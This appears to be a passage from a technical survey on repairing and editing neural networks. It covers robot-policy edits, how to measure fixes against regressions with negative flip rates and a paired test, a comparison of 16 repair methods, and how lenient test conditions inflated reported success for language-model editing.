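The hammer repair mainly trained the robot to try again after a missed strike, and its recovery rate rose from 22% to 48%. The robot still made the original slip. As with the edit that helped the simulated car over its ramp, a repair can work without removing the first mistake, as long as the robot can still recover from it. The basket policy had already been fine-tuned for its task, so further editing can help even after specialised training.

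Coelho and Solowjow also tried random changes as large as the real edits, and these random changes had no consistent effect. When they reversed the bell edit, the gripper rose instead of descending, successes fell from 91 to 64 in 100 scenes, and the robot hovered above the bell more often. Reversing the basket edit cut successes from 70 to 34. These controls are good evidence that the added movements caused the improvements.

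Two of the five tasks showed no clear gain. Lowering the robot's approach to a can raised success only from 38% to 41%, and no edit for pressing a switch did well enough to reach the final test. Coelho and Solowjow conclude that the method works best when the stuck state is easy to recognise and a simple movement can correct it.

Zhang and colleagues had similar difficulty with problems other than misread words. In 13 other sessions, on problems such as changed camera positions and recovery from failed grasps, Astra discarded its edit 12 times, and the one edit it kept produced no significant gain. In one set of tests, failed runs had no more switches per step between opening and closing the gripper than successful runs did. But failed runs lasted longer, and 141 of the 178 contained at least six switches, which made switching look like a cause of failure. An edit that made the gripper reopen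 more often after an empty grasp changed the number of successes from 213 to 208 out of 352.

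## Checking that a repair worked and broke nothing else

A repair can raise the score on the inputs used to find it without improving the network. Suppose a search tries 100 useless edits on a set of 200 images. Each edit changes 20 decisions, and each change is equally likely to fix an error or break a correct answer. By luck alone, the best of the 100 edits will fix about 11 more decisions than it breaks, an apparent gain in accuracy of more than 5 percentage points. That edit's expected gain on new images is zero.

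To avoid a misleading result, an engineer can divide the data into four sets: a training set for the original network, a repair set containing the failures to correct, a validation set for choosing between candidate repairs, and a test set for measuring the chosen one. An engineer who sees the test result and then tries another repair has used the test set for validation, and needs new data for the final measurement.

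### Counting fixed and broken inputs

Running the old and new networks on the same test inputs shows which decisions changed. Here is a possible result for 1,000 inputs.

| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Old network wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Three measures summarise the table:

accuracy change = (fixed − broken) / all inputs = (130 − 100)/1,000 = 3 percentage points

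repair rate = fixed / old errors = 130/200 = 65%

negative flip rate = broken / all inputs = 100/1,000 = 10%

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for a regression. If a network had 800 correct answers before a repair, and the repair corrects 130 errors but introduces 100 new ones, accuracy rises even though one in eight of the previously correct answers is now wrong. A user who had learned when to trust the old network would probably notice the new errors before the corrections.

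Replacing one language model with another often causes many negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the new model's overall gain was smaller.

### Ruling out chance

A gain of 3 points on 1,000 inputs could be luck. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test from 1947 that uses only the inputs on which the two networks differ. If a repair made no difference overall, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. With n changed results, of which f are fixes, the probability of at least f fixes by chance is

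p = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from f to n

In the table, n is 230 and f is 130, so the probability is about 3%. The same 3-point gain would be stronger evidence if fewer decisions had changed. If the repair had fixed 40 inputs and broken 10, for example, the probability would be about 1 in 80,000.

Kübler and colleagues designed their version of the paired test to detect a decline, so it counts breaks instead of fixes. They calculate that if a model has 50% accuracy and 10% of its results change, treating the two accuracy scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, which could lead an engineer to dismiss a real decline as noise. In their experiments, the test could detect declines as small as 0.3%.

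The test only compares the number of fixes with the number of breaks. A repair that fixed 100 inputs and broke 100 would appear harmless, so the engineer still has to examine the broken inputs. Finding no broken inputs doesn't guarantee that there are none. If a repair broke 0.3% of all inputs, a check of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

Some flips occur without any repair. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). As a result, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different hardware or in a different batch of requests. Running the original network twice shows how many flips to expect from rounding alone.

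A second control is a random edit the same size as the real one, like those researchers tried on Qwen and the robot policies. A third is the simplest alternative to a repair, such as changing a setting or rewording the prompt.

### Why developers rarely use repair tools

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers. The later comparison of repair methods (You and colleagues) cites these interviews as evidence that industry has not adopted the methods, and gives two reasons. Developers doubt the published results, because researchers test on different datasets and sometimes use part of the test set for the repair. They also fear that a repair aimed only at correct answers will damage other properties, such as fairness or resistance to small changes in the input.

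*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports similar doubts about full automation from preliminary interviews with four researchers, one of whom had also worked in industry. One interviewee argued that a tool meant to do everything relies on more assumptions, so one of them will fail sooner. The interviewees preferred separate tools that a person could combine. That may suit existing practice, since *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn and Yang) found that 18 practitioners working on image models handled failures in very different ways.

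Customers may also expect more than repair can deliver. According to Fujitsu's *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, many expect a network update to break nothing, as they would expect of an update to conventional software. Some need only overall accuracy to hold, while others need every correct answer in a class to stay correct.

Fujitsu's engineers tried to meet the stricter requirement on a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes. They used a simplified version of NeuRecover because nobody had recorded the network's training history. After trying 66 settings, they could repair errors on front and rear views without regressions, though accuracy improved only slightly. They could not do the same for partly hidden cars. When they ruled out every regression on both the training and test data, very few repairs remained, sometimes one or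 none.

### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

You and colleagues addressed both of the developers' concerns by testing 16 repair methods under the same conditions. They had collected 36 methods but left out one as too old and 19 they could not reproduce or adapt. They tested the methods on five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for photographs in 1,000 classes. Each classifier had separate training, validation, repair and test sets. They ran every method three times and used the validation set to choose the best repaired network.

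Many methods did not work on every classifier. Of the 80 combinations of method and classifier, 17 gave no usable result. In ten, the method did not suit the network or the data. REASSURE, for example, needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers. Two more attempts failed, one because it ran out of memory. In the other five, the repair lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Three of the six data and retraining methods and five of the eight neuron methods worked on all five classifiers, but neither layer method did.

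The table shows averages for each type of method. The accuracy changes are relative, so a rise from 80% to 83% would count as 3.75%.

| What the method changes | Methods | Accuracy change | Repair rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data or the whole network | 6 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected layers | 2 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons | 8 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

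Data and retraining methods did best on accuracy and repair rate, but their average accuracy change of +0.17% appears to leave out their worst results. All five repairs that lowered accuracy by more than 10% came from this group, and You and colleagues give no scores for them. The averages for layer methods come from only six results.

The reported repair rates make sense only as shares of the original errors, although the printed formula divides the number of fixed inputs by all test inputs. The digit classifier was 97.9% accurate, so by that formula no repair could score above 2.1%, yet several methods have repair rates above 20% on it. The results for Apricot, a method that adjusts a network using copies trained on parts of the data, confirm that the rates are shares of errors. It fixed over 70% of the errors on digits, or about 1.5% of all images, and broke 0.39%. The difference is close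 to the reported accuracy gain of 1.18%.

As with the 8-bit conversions, accuracy could stay almost the same while many individual decisions changed. Editable Training, which retrains a network with a different objective, fixed 36.49% of the errors of a classifier that was 65.54% accurate, or 12.6% of all images. But the repaired network misclassified another 12.39% of images that the original had classified correctly, so accuracy hardly changed. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, caused almost no regressions but fixed no errors on four of the five classifiers. In general, the methods that changed a network most fixed the most errors and caused the most regressions.

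Only 11 of the 63 usable results combined a repair rate above 5% with no loss of accuracy, and 10 of these came from data or retraining methods. Three methods, including GenMuNN, avoided losing accuracy on every classifier they could repair.

Repair worked less well on larger networks. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on the 8-layer network to 2.62% on one with 69 layers, and on the largest network it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne fixed 0.34% of the largest network's errors. Because each network had its own dataset, harder images may explain part of this decline. Data and retraining methods that made only modest changes, such as HUDD, worked best on the largest network.

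Effects on other properties varied. To measure robustness, You and colleagues counted how often a small, deliberate change to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On images of digits, Apricot reduced this rate by 70% and Editable Training by 80%. HUDD made networks less robust in every test, possibly because it retrains on a limited set of failures. Most methods had little effect on fairness, measured as the difference in a network's results between groups. But on a classifier of faces, one neuron method reduced the gap between racial groups by 34%, and a layer method widened it by 44%.

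No method was among the best on every measure. In the tests, combining the old and repaired networks, for instance by averaging their confidence scores for each answer, could reduce the side effects while keeping accuracy fairly high, but it requires running two networks for every decision. All the tests used image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to language models.

### How easy tests inflated success on language models

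Earlier studies had reported that editing methods for language models, such as ROME, succeeded in changing facts about 96% of the time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six of these methods to correct a language model's wrong answers to questions. Under ordinary test conditions, the edited models answered only 38.5% of those questions correctly on average.

Harder questions were not the main reason. On ZsRE, one of the question sets that earlier researchers had used, average success also fell, from 95.6% to 43.8%, once Yang and colleagues changed how they tested the answers. They traced the difference to four features of the older tests:

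- The test repeated the exact question used for the edit, with no instructions before it.
- The program supplied the correct answer so far before the model chose each new token, a practice called teacher forcing. If the right answer was "Horacio Coppola" and the model began with "Juan", the program replaced this with "Horacio" before asking for the next word.
- Partly correct answers earned partial credit.
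- The program cut the model off once its answer was as long as the correct one.

The table shows the effect of removing these features one after another, for 3,000 questions and the model Llama-3-8b. WISE stores new facts in an added memory.

| Test conditions | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
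| No teacher forcing | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| No partial credit | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| No cut-off | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

For ROME and fine-tuning, the largest drop came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of this behavior may come from the original model rather than the edit. Running the original model without a cut-off on questions it already answers correctly would help to separate the two causes.

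Those results come from testing one edit at a time, each made to the original model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in succession, average success fell to 9.3%, and the average score on unrelated questions was 21.3%. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%. In a smaller test of another method, later edits quickly undid earlier ones. The models are small and old by current standards, but the flaws in the tests would inflate the results for any model.

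### Signs of a false repair

A repaired model can answer correctly even under realistic conditions by using a new shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods based on the same approach as ROME. One edit changed the model's answer for the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers then asked the edited model to complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same sentence ending in "is not".

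On one set of such facts, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 96–98% of the plain sentences but also to 67–77% of the negated ones. The edits had apparently linked the name to the word "English" largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. In a second check, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, was asked whether the new fact was true or false. It answered correctly only 27–37% of the time, although it completed the plain sentence correctly 65–94% of the time.

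The negation problem was less severe on another set of facts, where Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated sentences, though fewer of the edits had worked. An engineer should also test the original model on the negated sentences, because it may already handle "not" badly.

Other false repairs need different checks.

| Sign of a false repair | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The repair works only on the inputs used to make it | Test new examples of the same failure, including reworded questions |
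| The new answer also appears where it is wrong | Negate the question, or change the detail that should reverse the decision |
| Errors move from one class or group to another | Count fixed and broken inputs separately for each class and group |
| The network has stopped using one misleading feature but relies on another | Change all the suspected features, separately and together |
| The score rises because of the answer's length or format | Remove the length limit and mark the content separately from the format |
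| A random edit or a simple change of settings works as well | Run both as controls on the same inputs |
| Single decisions improve but whole runs still fail | Run the policy from start to finish, from many starting states |
| The fault returns after further training or editing | Repeat the original failure tests after every change |
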